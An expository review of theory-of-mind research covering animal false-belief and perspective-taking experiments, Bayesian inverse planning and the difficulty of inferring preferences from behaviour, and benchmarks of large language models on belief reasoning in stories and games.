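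All the apes then watched the same film. A man saw King Kong put an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier with his legs still showing. King Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came out and reached towards a point between the boxes for six seconds. Apes that had found the barrier opaque should have expected him to search the first box, but those that had seen through it should not, because the man would have seen King Kong take the object away.

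Of the 47 apes, 30 looked at either box while the man was reaching. The 13 that had experienced the barrier as opaque spent more time looking at the first box, while the 17 that had seen through it showed no preference. This difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033), but the groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46).

This result is important but not very secure. The effect appeared only in looking time, whereas the 2016 study relied mainly on first looks. Kano and colleagues had planned to use both measures, and they note that looking time has also given more consistent results in studies of humans. They also switched from black to white barriers during the study, after one chimpanzee was afraid of the original black version and the see-through black cloth was hard to see through. They analysed only the data for the white barriers.

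If the result holds, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them cannot explain it alone. The man's actions were identical for both groups, so the rule does not predict which group should look at the first box. A sceptic can modify the rule so that people search where they last had a clear line of sight to the object. On this account, the apes learned from their own experience only whether the cloth blocks lines of sight, as they might learn that a wall does.

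Meltzoff and Brooks reply that an animal that learns this has still learned something about seeing from its own experience and applied it to someone else. Robert Lurz and colleagues have also tried to separate seeing from lines of sight by using mirrors, which let a person see something without facing it. They found that chimpanzees gesture to people in mirrors. Kano and colleagues take this as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation, though it comes from a different kind of test.

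### Dogs and barriers

Dogs do well in perspective-taking tests when they can see what might block a person's view. *Canine perspective-taking* (Huber and Lonardo, 2023) reviews studies in which dogs stole forbidden food more often when a person closed her eyes or turned her back. In other studies, dogs preferred to steal from behind an opaque barrier. When two people recommend different containers, dogs tend to follow the one who could see where the food went. In one version, the only difference was that one person had held their hands over their eyes and the other over their cheeks. Huber and Lonardo take such results as signs that pet dogs may respond to people's knowledge, intentions and beliefs as well as to what people can see.

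Nearly all these tests gave dogs a visible cue, such as covered eyes or a solid barrier. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) removed this cue in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. They put a transparent screen inside one wooden tunnel and an opaque screen inside another. The dogs could look through the tunnels, one blue and one yellow, before the test, but could not see the screens from where they started it.

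To check that the dogs remembered the screens, the experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping sounds with a knife and board. Of the 32 dogs in the first experiment, 23 went first to the tunnel they could see through. The experimenter then knelt in view and looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket at its far end. The dogs looked first towards that side 60% of the time, reliably more than chance, but where they looked did not depend on whether she could see through the tunnel.

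In the second experiment, the experimenter told 60 other dogs not to eat the food on two plates, one at the dog's end of each tunnel. She then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. A dog that considered what she could see should have stolen first from the plate by the opaque screen, but the dogs showed no preference. They waited longer before stealing than when she had left the room, so her presence still affected them.

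Most dogs in the first experiment therefore knew which tunnel they could see through themselves, but did not seem to apply this to the experimenter. This is weak evidence of a difference between dogs and apes, since Karg's chimpanzees also failed when the test measured gaze-following. Also, the experimenter had put both buckets in place, so a dog might have thought she was looking towards a bucket she knew was there. The stealing test is a better comparison because Karg's chimpanzees passed a similar one. But the dogs could take both pieces of food, and usually did, so they had little reason to care which they took first.

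West-Brownbill and colleagues adapted the goggles test for dogs differently and also found no sign that the dogs used their own experience to judge what a person could see. Perhaps dogs rely on what they can see at the time, and treat a person as watching when her face or eyes are visible. This would work with most people, but it would consistently fail with someone who can see the dog without being visible, for example through a camera. In an earlier study, dogs did not try to conceal their approach to forbidden food from a person who was present but out of the dogs' sight.

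### Telling someone who does not know

A person who doesn't know where something is needs different help from one who does. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested whether three male bonobos would take this into account. A bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups while his human partner sat across the table. In practice trials, the partner saw where the food was hidden and always lifted the correct cup, and the bonobo got the food.

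In the test, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food was being hidden. It was either solid or had a window he could see through. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the partner behaved the same way in both conditions. He looked over the cups, asked aloud where the food was and waited ten seconds. Each bonobo had 24 trials in each condition.

The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.4 times higher when the partner had not seen the food being hidden. The bonobos also pointed sooner in these trials, although this partly repeats the first result because the researchers assigned the maximum time to trials in which the bonobo did not point. When the bonobos pointed, they usually pointed at the correct cup. One of the three, Nyota, also pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, so he was not just reaching for the food.

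In a letter, *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) accept that the bonobos pointed to change what their partner would do, but doubt that they represented his ignorance. They give the example of a prisoner chained up in a witch's dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. If a stranger walked past, the prisoner would bang on the window and point at the key without knowing what the stranger knows. Similarly, the bonobos might recognise when a partner knows where the food is, and in all other cases have no expectations about him and point as a precaution.

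Royka and Santos propose testing whether apes make specific predictions about an ignorant person. For example, researchers could test whether apes expect him to look for information, and whether they are surprised if he finds the food on his first try when it could be in any of 50 places. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye endorse this proposal and concede that their experiment alone can't rule out the alternative. They still think that apes represent ignorance, partly because other studies suggest that apes track beliefs.

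The two sides disagree only about the trials in which the partner doesn't know where the food is. Both think the bonobos could tell when he did know. In another letter, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) questions even that. In the practice trials, the bonobos learned that they would get the food without pointing if their partner could see it being hidden, and the trials with the window were almost the same. With the solid barrier, a bonobo that didn't point got the food only a third of the time. The bonobos may therefore have learned when pointing helps them get food, either during the experiment or earlier, while living with people.

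Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, which counts against part of this explanation but does not rule out habits formed in the practice trials or earlier in life. Tauzin also cites his own study, in which a larger number of apes adapted their pointing without practice but, unlike human infants, did not give better information to a partner who lacked it. Townrow and Krupenye think that apes need to be good at pointing and to have a partner they know will help. The practice trials provide such a partner, but they also give the apes a chance to learn the rule that Tauzin describes.

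### Advice from someone who is mistaken

In 2021, Lonardo's group ran a preregistered test of how 260 dogs respond to misleading advice, described in *Popperian Dogs* (2026), a review of reasoning in dogs. Each dog watched someone put food in one bucket and then move the food to another. A second person, the adviser, had either seen the move or been out of the room. She then recommended the first bucket, which was now empty.

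Most dogs, though not terriers, followed the mistaken adviser more often than the one who knew where the food was. The dogs had seen where the food went, so they did not need advice. If they understood that the adviser was mistaken, they had an especially good reason to ignore her.

Guran, Lonardo and colleagues ran almost the same test with children aged five and six, using stickers instead of food (*Investigating belief understanding in children in a nonverbal ambiguous displacement and communication setting*, 2023). The adviser spoke French, which the children did not understand. In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues tested 240 dogs with an adviser who could hear but not see where the food went.

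| Participants | Chose the empty container when the adviser was mistaken | Chose it when she knew |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 2021 (first experiment) | 48% | 29% |
| Children aged 5–6 | 34% | 45% |
| Dogs, 2025 (adviser listened) | 50% | 39% |

The children chose the container with the sticker more often than chance when the adviser was mistaken, but only at chance level when she knew where the sticker was. They may have wondered whether a well-informed adviser was trying to show them something else. But the children's choices did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and their pattern did not differ significantly from the dogs' (p = 0.06), so the contrast between the species is only suggestive.

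Dogs might follow a mistaken person more often for several reasons. Guran and colleagues suggest that dogs may see a mistaken person's advice as an honest error, but treat the same advice as deceitful when it comes from someone who knows better. Lonardo and colleagues suggest that another individual's belief can automatically interfere with the dog's own judgement. They cite a study in which chimpanzees searched closer to the place where a person wrongly thought there was food. Neither explanation requires the dog to reason that a person who missed the move will give bad advice.

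A behaviour rule could also explain the 2021 result. The adviser was in the room during the move in one condition and absent in the other, and the dogs may have responded to that difference without considering what she believed. In the 2025 study, Lonardo and colleagues therefore had the adviser stay in the room and face the wall in both conditions. The bucket lids had bells, so she could hear when someone opened one. To give her a false belief, the experimenter who hid the food moved it silently to a bucket whose bells had no clappers. In a third condition, the move was just as silent, but the adviser turned round and watched it. If the dogs were reacting only to the sounds, they should have treated this condition like the false-belief condition.

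The dogs followed the mistaken adviser 50% of the time, compared with 39% when she had heard the move and 38% when she had watched it. The pattern was the same as in 2021, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.22). Poor memory is unlikely to explain why so many dogs chose the empty bucket, because only about 4% went to the wrong bucket in practice trials when the adviser recommended the correct one.

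The researchers had chosen the number of dogs to detect a difference as large as the 19 percentage points they found in 2021, but the new difference was only 11. In the combined data from both studies, the dogs did follow the mistaken adviser significantly more often. But those data include the earlier result that the new experiment was meant to check, so they don't independently confirm it. The effect may be real but smaller when the adviser's behaviour gives the dogs no cues. The adviser also behaved oddly, staying motionless with her back to the room, and the dogs may not have realised that she was listening.

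If the pattern is real, dogs are most likely to be misled by advice from a well-meaning person whose information is out of date, even when the dogs have seen that she is wrong.

### More than a rule, less than a belief

Simple rules about what people do can still explain where the apes looked in 2016, how they helped the man, and how dogs responded to advice in 2021. Reward learning can explain the bonobos' pointing. Only the results of the goggles tests that apes passed are hard to explain in these ways. In those tests, Kano's apes and Karg's food-stealing chimpanzees applied their own experience of a barrier to someone else, though a sceptic can still argue that they were tracking lines of sight.

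Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed an ability somewhere between following rules and understanding beliefs. In their account, a "minimal" mind reader keeps a record of which objects someone has had in view and where that person last encountered them. It expects the person to act as if the objects were still there, even if they have since moved. This is more flexible than a rule about a particular cue, because anything that affects what the person encounters can change the record, including a barrier the observer knows only from its own experience.

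A minimal mind reader could pass all the false-belief tests described here, because they all concern where an object is. It would need to keep a record of what the person has encountered, separate from its own knowledge, but it would not need to represent how the person thinks about the object. Apperly and Butterfill think that human adults can do both, using the minimal system for quick predictions and a slower, more effortful one to reason about genuine beliefs.

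The difference should show up when someone does not realise that two things are the same. Suppose a man sees a masked burglar run into a shed, without realising that the burglar is his neighbour Tom. A minimal mind reader that knows who is behind the mask would record that the man last encountered Tom in the shed. If the man then wanted to borrow Tom's ladder, the minimal mind reader would expect him to look for Tom in the shed, whereas most people would expect him to ring Tom's doorbell. Kano and colleagues therefore propose testing whether apes can track false beliefs about identity.

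## What an observer must assume to infer a goal from behaviour

An observer must assume that people look for things where they last saw them to predict that a man will search the box where he last saw his stone. Every inference from behaviour to a goal depends on a similar assumption about how people act on what they want. Cognitive scientists have expressed these assumptions mathematically, which makes it possible to work out what happens when one of them is wrong.

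### Working backwards from an action

People who want something usually do something sensible to get it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that we infer goals by running this principle in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the prior, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw the action. P(action | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the action would be if the person had that goal. Multiplying the two gives each possible goal a score, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The result, P(goal | action), is how probable the goal is after the observer has seen the action.

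To fill in the likelihood, the observer needs a rule for how people choose. Baker and colleagues use one that is noisily rational, meaning that people usually pick the best action but sometimes pick a worse one:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is how much it helps reach the goal, minus a penalty for things like distance. β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose a woman is walking to the station, which takes five minutes by the direct street and seven by the street with the bakery, and each minute lowers a route's value by one unit. She takes the direct street 88% of the time if β is 1, but only 55% of the time if β is 0.1. Seeing her on the bakery street is therefore good evidence that she wants something other than the station only if people choose reliably.

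*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists use the same rule but interpret it differently. In their models, the person always picks the best option, and the choice only looks random because the observer can't see everything that matters to her. The woman may be avoiding a neighbour, for example. So a low β can reflect what the observer doesn't know as well as the person's carelessness.

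To test their account, Baker and colleagues showed people a dot moving through simple mazes and told them it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people judged which of three marked places the dot was heading for. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to one of the places. When the dot went around the wall instead, people judged that place less likely to be the goal than when the wall had no gap. In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched several journeys and predicted the dot's route from a new starting point.

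The researchers compared people's ratings with four models, each with different assumptions about goals. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the model assumes about the goal | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is one fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
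| It can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model fitted people's judgements very closely in each experiment, but it was not always the same model, so people seem to change their assumptions about goals to suit the situation. The last model is a simple rule, much like the behaviour rules that sceptics propose for animals, and it did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. It failed mainly when the dot's latest step was ambiguous but its earlier path was not. In the third experiment, it could not take into account the dot's repeated detours through the same spot.

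These correlations show that the models agree with people, not that they are right about them. The models also had three built-in assumptions: that the dot wanted to save distance, that its moves always succeeded, and that it knew the layout of the maze. Because of the last assumption, the models could not represent a mistaken belief. Baker and colleagues describe how to add beliefs, but this makes the calculations much harder.

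### When more evidence makes the observer more wrong

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering someone who is trying to get up a hill. We can apply the same reasoning to a person who drops food instead of handing it over, as in the unwilling–unable test. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person is willing to give the food. A willing person accidentally drops it with probability 0.1. An unwilling person usually keeps it, and drops it with probability 0.02. After one drop, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a willing person and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for an unwilling person. The probability that the person is willing is now 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83. A second drop raises it to 0.96.

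Now suppose the observer thinks willing people almost never fumble, and puts the probability at 0.001 instead of 0.1. The probability that the person is willing then falls to about 0.05 after one drop and about 0.002 after two. Only the assumption about fumbling has changed, but this observer becomes surer of the wrong answer with each drop.

A wrong initial belief does much less harm. The observer in the second row of this table starts out suspicious of people but is right about how often they fumble.

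| Observer | Before | One drop | Two drops | Three drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate assumptions | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Too suspicious at first | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Thinks willing people almost never fumble | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

Here, systematic misreading means an error like the one in the last row. The observer gets a certain kind of behaviour wrong in the same direction every time, and seeing more of that behaviour makes the error worse. Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, and evidence gradually corrects a bad prior, but neither happens when the observer is wrong about what people with a given goal tend to do.

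The assumption doesn't have to be exact. An observer who thought that willing people drop food 5% of the time, half the true rate, would still put the probability that the person is willing at 0.71 after one drop and 0.86 after two. The conclusion reverses only if the observer thinks that willing people drop food less often than unwilling people do. Other behaviour can correct that mistake, since a person who hands over the food is obviously willing, but the mistake lasts if the observer sees only failures.

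### Telling wants from mistakes

The observer could try to correct the error by watching willing people and counting how often they fumble, but would first need to know which people are willing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no amount of observation solves this problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function specifies how much the person wants each outcome. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and slips. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would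 add nothing.

Even then, different combinations of reward and planner fit the behaviour equally well. A chess player who wants to win and always finds the best move will make the same move in every position as one who wants to lose but always picks the move that serves her goal least. In general, a perfect maximiser of any reward acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative. If we allow any planner at all, we can match any behaviour with any reward.

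Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

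We would expect to find out whether Alice wants money or Bob's affection by watching her in other situations, such as when she sees Bob's cards. Armstrong accepts this in a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but argues that it works only because we already assume a lot about how people behave. Alice could in principle want Bob's affection and yet always act as if she wanted money. Her behaviour wouldn't rule this out, but we dismiss the possibility because it doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

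Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about a person's reward, even when the observer knows exactly how the person chooses. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such an observer can recover the reward only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that watching a fully rational person in enough different environments would resolve most of the ambiguity that matters. If the person might be irrational, though, it would not show which actions are mistakes.

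### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists normally reject ridiculous explanations by preferring simpler ones, but this hardly helps to reject the idea that a chess player who wins wants to lose and is perfectly bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By this measure, the player who wants to lose is hardly more complicated than the one who wants to win, because her program needs only an extra minus sign on the reward and another on the planner.

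The simplest explanations, which need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, are worse still. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing at that moment, which would mean that the person who dropped the food wanted to drop it.

A realistic explanation has to be longer because it must specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. For example, people pay more or less for something after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to separate this effect from how much they actually like chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them,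 so an observer cannot learn from behaviour alone which mistakes people make or how large they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and present it as a conjecture. They prove the results about reversed and trivial explanations, but the proofs assume a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. An observer who relies on simplicity alone therefore has no reason to prefer the explanation we consider right, and probably has some reason to reject it.

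### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that we did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably. In his later post, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" and suggests finding out which assumptions people use and giving them to machines.

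A commenter on the post objects that this only replaces one problem with another, because a person's assumptions are no easier to identify from behaviour than their preferences. Armstrong replies that we can look inside the person's head. If Alice were a computer program, we could read whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when her chances are bad. This would settle what she wants, as long as the part of the program labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. The reply is fair in principle, but nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

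Another approach is to assume one of the unknowns in order to infer the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win, so the researchers could infer how the players believed the direction of a serve affected their chances. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) do something similar with attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They point out that a driver from southern California may have learned to ignore ice on the road. We might conclude that this driver doesn't mind skidding if we assume that drivers notice everything, but if we already know that the driver wants to arrive safely, we can infer what he failed to notice.

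Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers with known biases. They were better at inferring a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a small penalty if hit, than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers with this bias usually paid attention to parked cars, so the bias seldom showed. An observer may therefore learn least about the errors with the most serious consequences. The same model of attention was used to generate the behaviour and to interpret it, so the study shows that the method works when the observer has the right general model. Real drivers may not fit that model as well.

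An observer can also ask the person what she wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that if two sets of preferences would produce the same record of behaviour, any method that uses only that record will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. A reliable statement from the person can help where more of the same record does not. But making a statement is also behaviour, and someone who wants to lose and is perfectly bad at it would also say that she wants to win. A statement helps because we assume, reasonably in the case of humans, that people usually know what they want and say so.

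### How accurate the assumptions have to be

No observer will have a perfect model of people, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that, in the worst case, a model that is almost right about how people behave can lead to a very wrong conclusion about what they want. This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because to prove it they had to invent a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

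For more ordinary behaviour, Hong and colleagues proved that the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour, so improving the model should improve the inference. Their main condition is that people respond to rewards consistently. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Some simple navigation problems do not meet this condition, but small errors in the model did little harm in the researchers' simulations or in a test with real people's behaviour.

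The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they use to measure the model's error, helps to explain the dropped food. The two observers' estimates of how often willing people fumble, 0.1 and 0.001, differ by less than ten percentage points, but this measure penalises a model heavily for treating something people really do as nearly impossible. An observer who is unsure how often people slip would do better to assume too many mistakes than almost none. That observer will reach conclusions more slowly, but is less likely to become certain of a wrong one.

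That protects an observer only against random slips. The usual choice rule treats each mistake as independent of the last, but people often repeat the same mistake. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that all the standard rules are too simple for humans, and work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each rule before the inference fails. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods also assume people's behaviour stays the same over time, when people are often still learning what they like.

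### Using one's own mind as the model

An observer using Bayes' rule can estimate the likelihood by any method, as long as the estimate is roughly correct about how people with a given goal behave. So inferring human goals requires humanlike cognition if that means having accurate assumptions about human goals and errors, but having those assumptions does not by itself require thinking as humans do.

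Simulation theorists reply that the easiest way to get those assumptions is to think as humans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who imagines being in her opponent's position, decides on a move, and expects the opponent to make it. She does not need to know any general facts about how people make decisions. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that we understand each other by using knowledge of how minds work, even if we can't put it into words.

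Simulation would explain how people come to share the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. If I use my own mind to work out what you would do, my prediction will include many of your biases, because I have them too. I don't have to measure how much an irrelevant number changes what you would pay for chocolate if it affects me too.

But simulation misleads an observer who differs from the person, as with the chimpanzee and the cement blocks. An observer with very steady hands might well put its own chance of dropping food at 0.001, and then mistake every fumble for a refusal. One commenter on Armstrong's post remarks that people may rely on little more than the assumption that other humans are human. A mind unlike ours cannot assume that people resemble it, so it needs another source of information about them.

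Baker and colleagues say their results fit either view, since the same calculation could describe someone applying a theory of rational action or someone running their own planning in reverse. They suggest measuring how people plan their own routes through a maze, then testing whether each person's habits predict how they interpret someone else's route. If people do run their own planning in reverse, those who take unusual routes should misread others in matching ways.

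## How AI systems read people in stories, games and images

Large language models learn about people mostly from text that people have written, much of which is about what people want, know and believe. The same text makes the models hard to test, because it includes psychologists' tests and discussions of the answers.

The models also improve quickly. A failure by a small model from 2024 may be weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, so we need to know how old and capable a model was before we draw strong conclusions from its score.

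### Questions about stories

In early tests, Michal Kosinski found that large language models could answer false-belief questions like the one about Sally's marble. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that they failed after trivial changes to the stories. If Anne moves the marble to a glass box, for example, Sally can see where it is when she comes back. But the story still reads much like the original, so a model that has learned how such stories usually end will answer that she looks in the basket. Natalie Shapira and colleagues also published a critical study, with a title that refers to Clever Hans. The models in those studies are long out of date, but researchers still design newer tests with shortcuts in mind.

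One response is to ask models to use a belief as well as name it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, distinguish explicit theory of mind, which is stating correctly what someone thinks, from applied theory of mind, which is using that understanding to predict or judge what they do. Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories in which a character doesn't know something important. For example, a woman might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model then answers three two-option questions: whether she knows the milk is sour, what she will do next, and whether that would be reasonable.

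Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, named the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It evidently tended to answer as if the woman knew what the story had told the reader. It correctly judged whether the behaviour was reasonable 26.2% of the time, and another model, GPT-oss-20B, did so only 3.1% of the time. A system with this error would regularly blame people for outcomes they could not have foreseen.

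When Saxena and colleagues reminded Llama of the character's mental state, its accuracy in predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%, which is not far above guessing. A little extra training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. Llama could therefore make some use of the belief but usually didn't, rather like the dogs that reacted differently to a teasing and a clumsy person but later showed no preference between them. Showing Llama worked examples instead raised its accuracy on predictions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgements to 14.0%, so help with one use of a belief did not carry over to another.

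The gap also depends on the test. It was at most 8.5 percentage points on a benchmark of longer stories with several characters, where the explicit and applied questions were less closely matched. On another benchmark, about how people's mental states change over time, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better on the applied questions. All three models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and are small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap exists in the leading models.

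*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest comparison for larger models. It reversed the Sally–Anne story, so that the model had to create the characters' beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move it. In a matching version, the model read a story that led to the same beliefs and answered questions about them. The table shows how often four models from 2025 succeeded at 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

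| Model | Answered every question about the beliefs | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of these models, which were among the best available in 2025, had a wide gap in the same direction as Llama's, but GPT-5 had none. Some of the gap in the other models may come from planning rather than theory of mind, because a model has to achieve all the goals at once through a series of actions but can answer the questions one at a time.

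Forty people did the same tasks with a click-and-drag display, after passing two easy ones. GPT-5 was the only model to beat them. Its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a military base, although the tasks had the same structure in each. GPT-5's success with the questions was also a poor predictor of its success with the actions. It created the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it had failed the questions, and answered the questions correctly in 62 where it failed to create the right beliefs. If GPT-5 used a single understanding of who believes what for both versions, we would expect its results on them to match more often.

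### Beliefs about beliefs

Tests for newer models often use questions about nested beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" These questions can be much easier than they look. If all four people were together when someone last moved the cake, the answer is where it is now. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked a widely used benchmark and found that only 2.5% of its four-layer questions depended on a different event for each layer. For 85% of the four-layer questions, the correct answer matched the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location.

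They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and gave them to four models far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). When the models answered directly, they averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on four-layer questions. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92.0% and 32.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, the average for four layers rose to 60.5%, so the low scores for direct answers underestimate what these models can do.

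People are bad at these questions too. In a small pilot, they answered 6.7% of the four-layer questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. They could not reread the stories, so we can't compare their scores directly with the models'. But the test requires more than people normally do when they understand each other, so failing it doesn't show that a model lacks an ordinary human skill.

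You et al. examined the internal workings of two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by blocking parts of the story and seeing how the answers changed. When the models got a question about two people wrong, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks, they usually answered with what Ben thinks. On questions with four layers of belief, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's matched the answer to a question with fewer layers. These answers depended on the paragraph that settled the simpler question, so the models had picked out a relevant event, but for the wrong question.

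In one method, the language model only lists who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, and an ordinary program then works out the nested belief. With extended reasoning, this division of work raised the average score on four-layer questions from 60.5% to 83.2%. The remaining errors arise when the model makes the lists from the story. When the researchers supplied correct lists for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. This approach works much like the minimal mind reader that Apperly and Butterfill describe, which keeps a record of what each person has encountered, but the method also records who knows what others saw. For this narrow task, an accurate record of who saw what is enough, and the process that uses it can be quite unlike human thought.

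### Games against an opponent

When a model is tested with a story, it gets all the evidence before it has to answer. In a repeated game, each player has to use the other's moves to work out what the other expects. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two such games, using model data collected between August and October 2025.

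In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect. The employer was a computer program that learned from the employee's choices over 150 rounds and also took into account how its own choices affected the employee.

Nobody can see how deeply a player is reasoning, so Sohail and colleagues estimated it by fitting cognitive models, which are mathematical accounts of how someone might choose. In the simplest model, the employee repeats choices that were rewarded. In the next, she bases her choice on how often she thinks the employer inspects. In the deepest, she also considers what the employer has learned from her past choices. If she has shirked three times in a row, the employer will probably expect her to shirk again, so she should work.

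Each account uses the history of the game to give a probability for the player's next choice. The researchers adjust settings such as learning speed until the player's actual choices are as probable as possible. If an account gives a probability of 0.8 to each of ten choices that a player made, it gives the whole series a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. Tossing a coin would give about 0.001, so the account makes the player's choices about 110 times more probable than chance does. A more complicated account can fit almost anything, so the researchers compare how well each one predicts choices left out of the fitting. They also simulate players who follow the account that predicts best and check whether the simulated players behave like the real ones.

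The deepest of the three accounts was the best fit for both people and GPT-5. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. The weaker models in the study, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model, earned less. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds and DeepSeek in nearly 99%, which made them easy to catch.

All three of these models earned more when the prompt asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 then did as well as people. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance; DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. Higher earnings alone therefore don't show that a model had started to read the employer's intentions. Perhaps making a prediction mainly led the models to vary their choices, since groups that switched more often tended to earn more.

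The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the programs became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly while GPT-5's rose. But the language models could consult a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had no list and only three seconds to choose, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from memory and time.

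The fit is also only approximate. In the inspection game, simulated players who followed the account that best fit GPT-5's choices switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%. Even a close fit would show only that GPT-5's choices resemble those of a player who reasons to a certain depth, not that it reaches them by the same steps.

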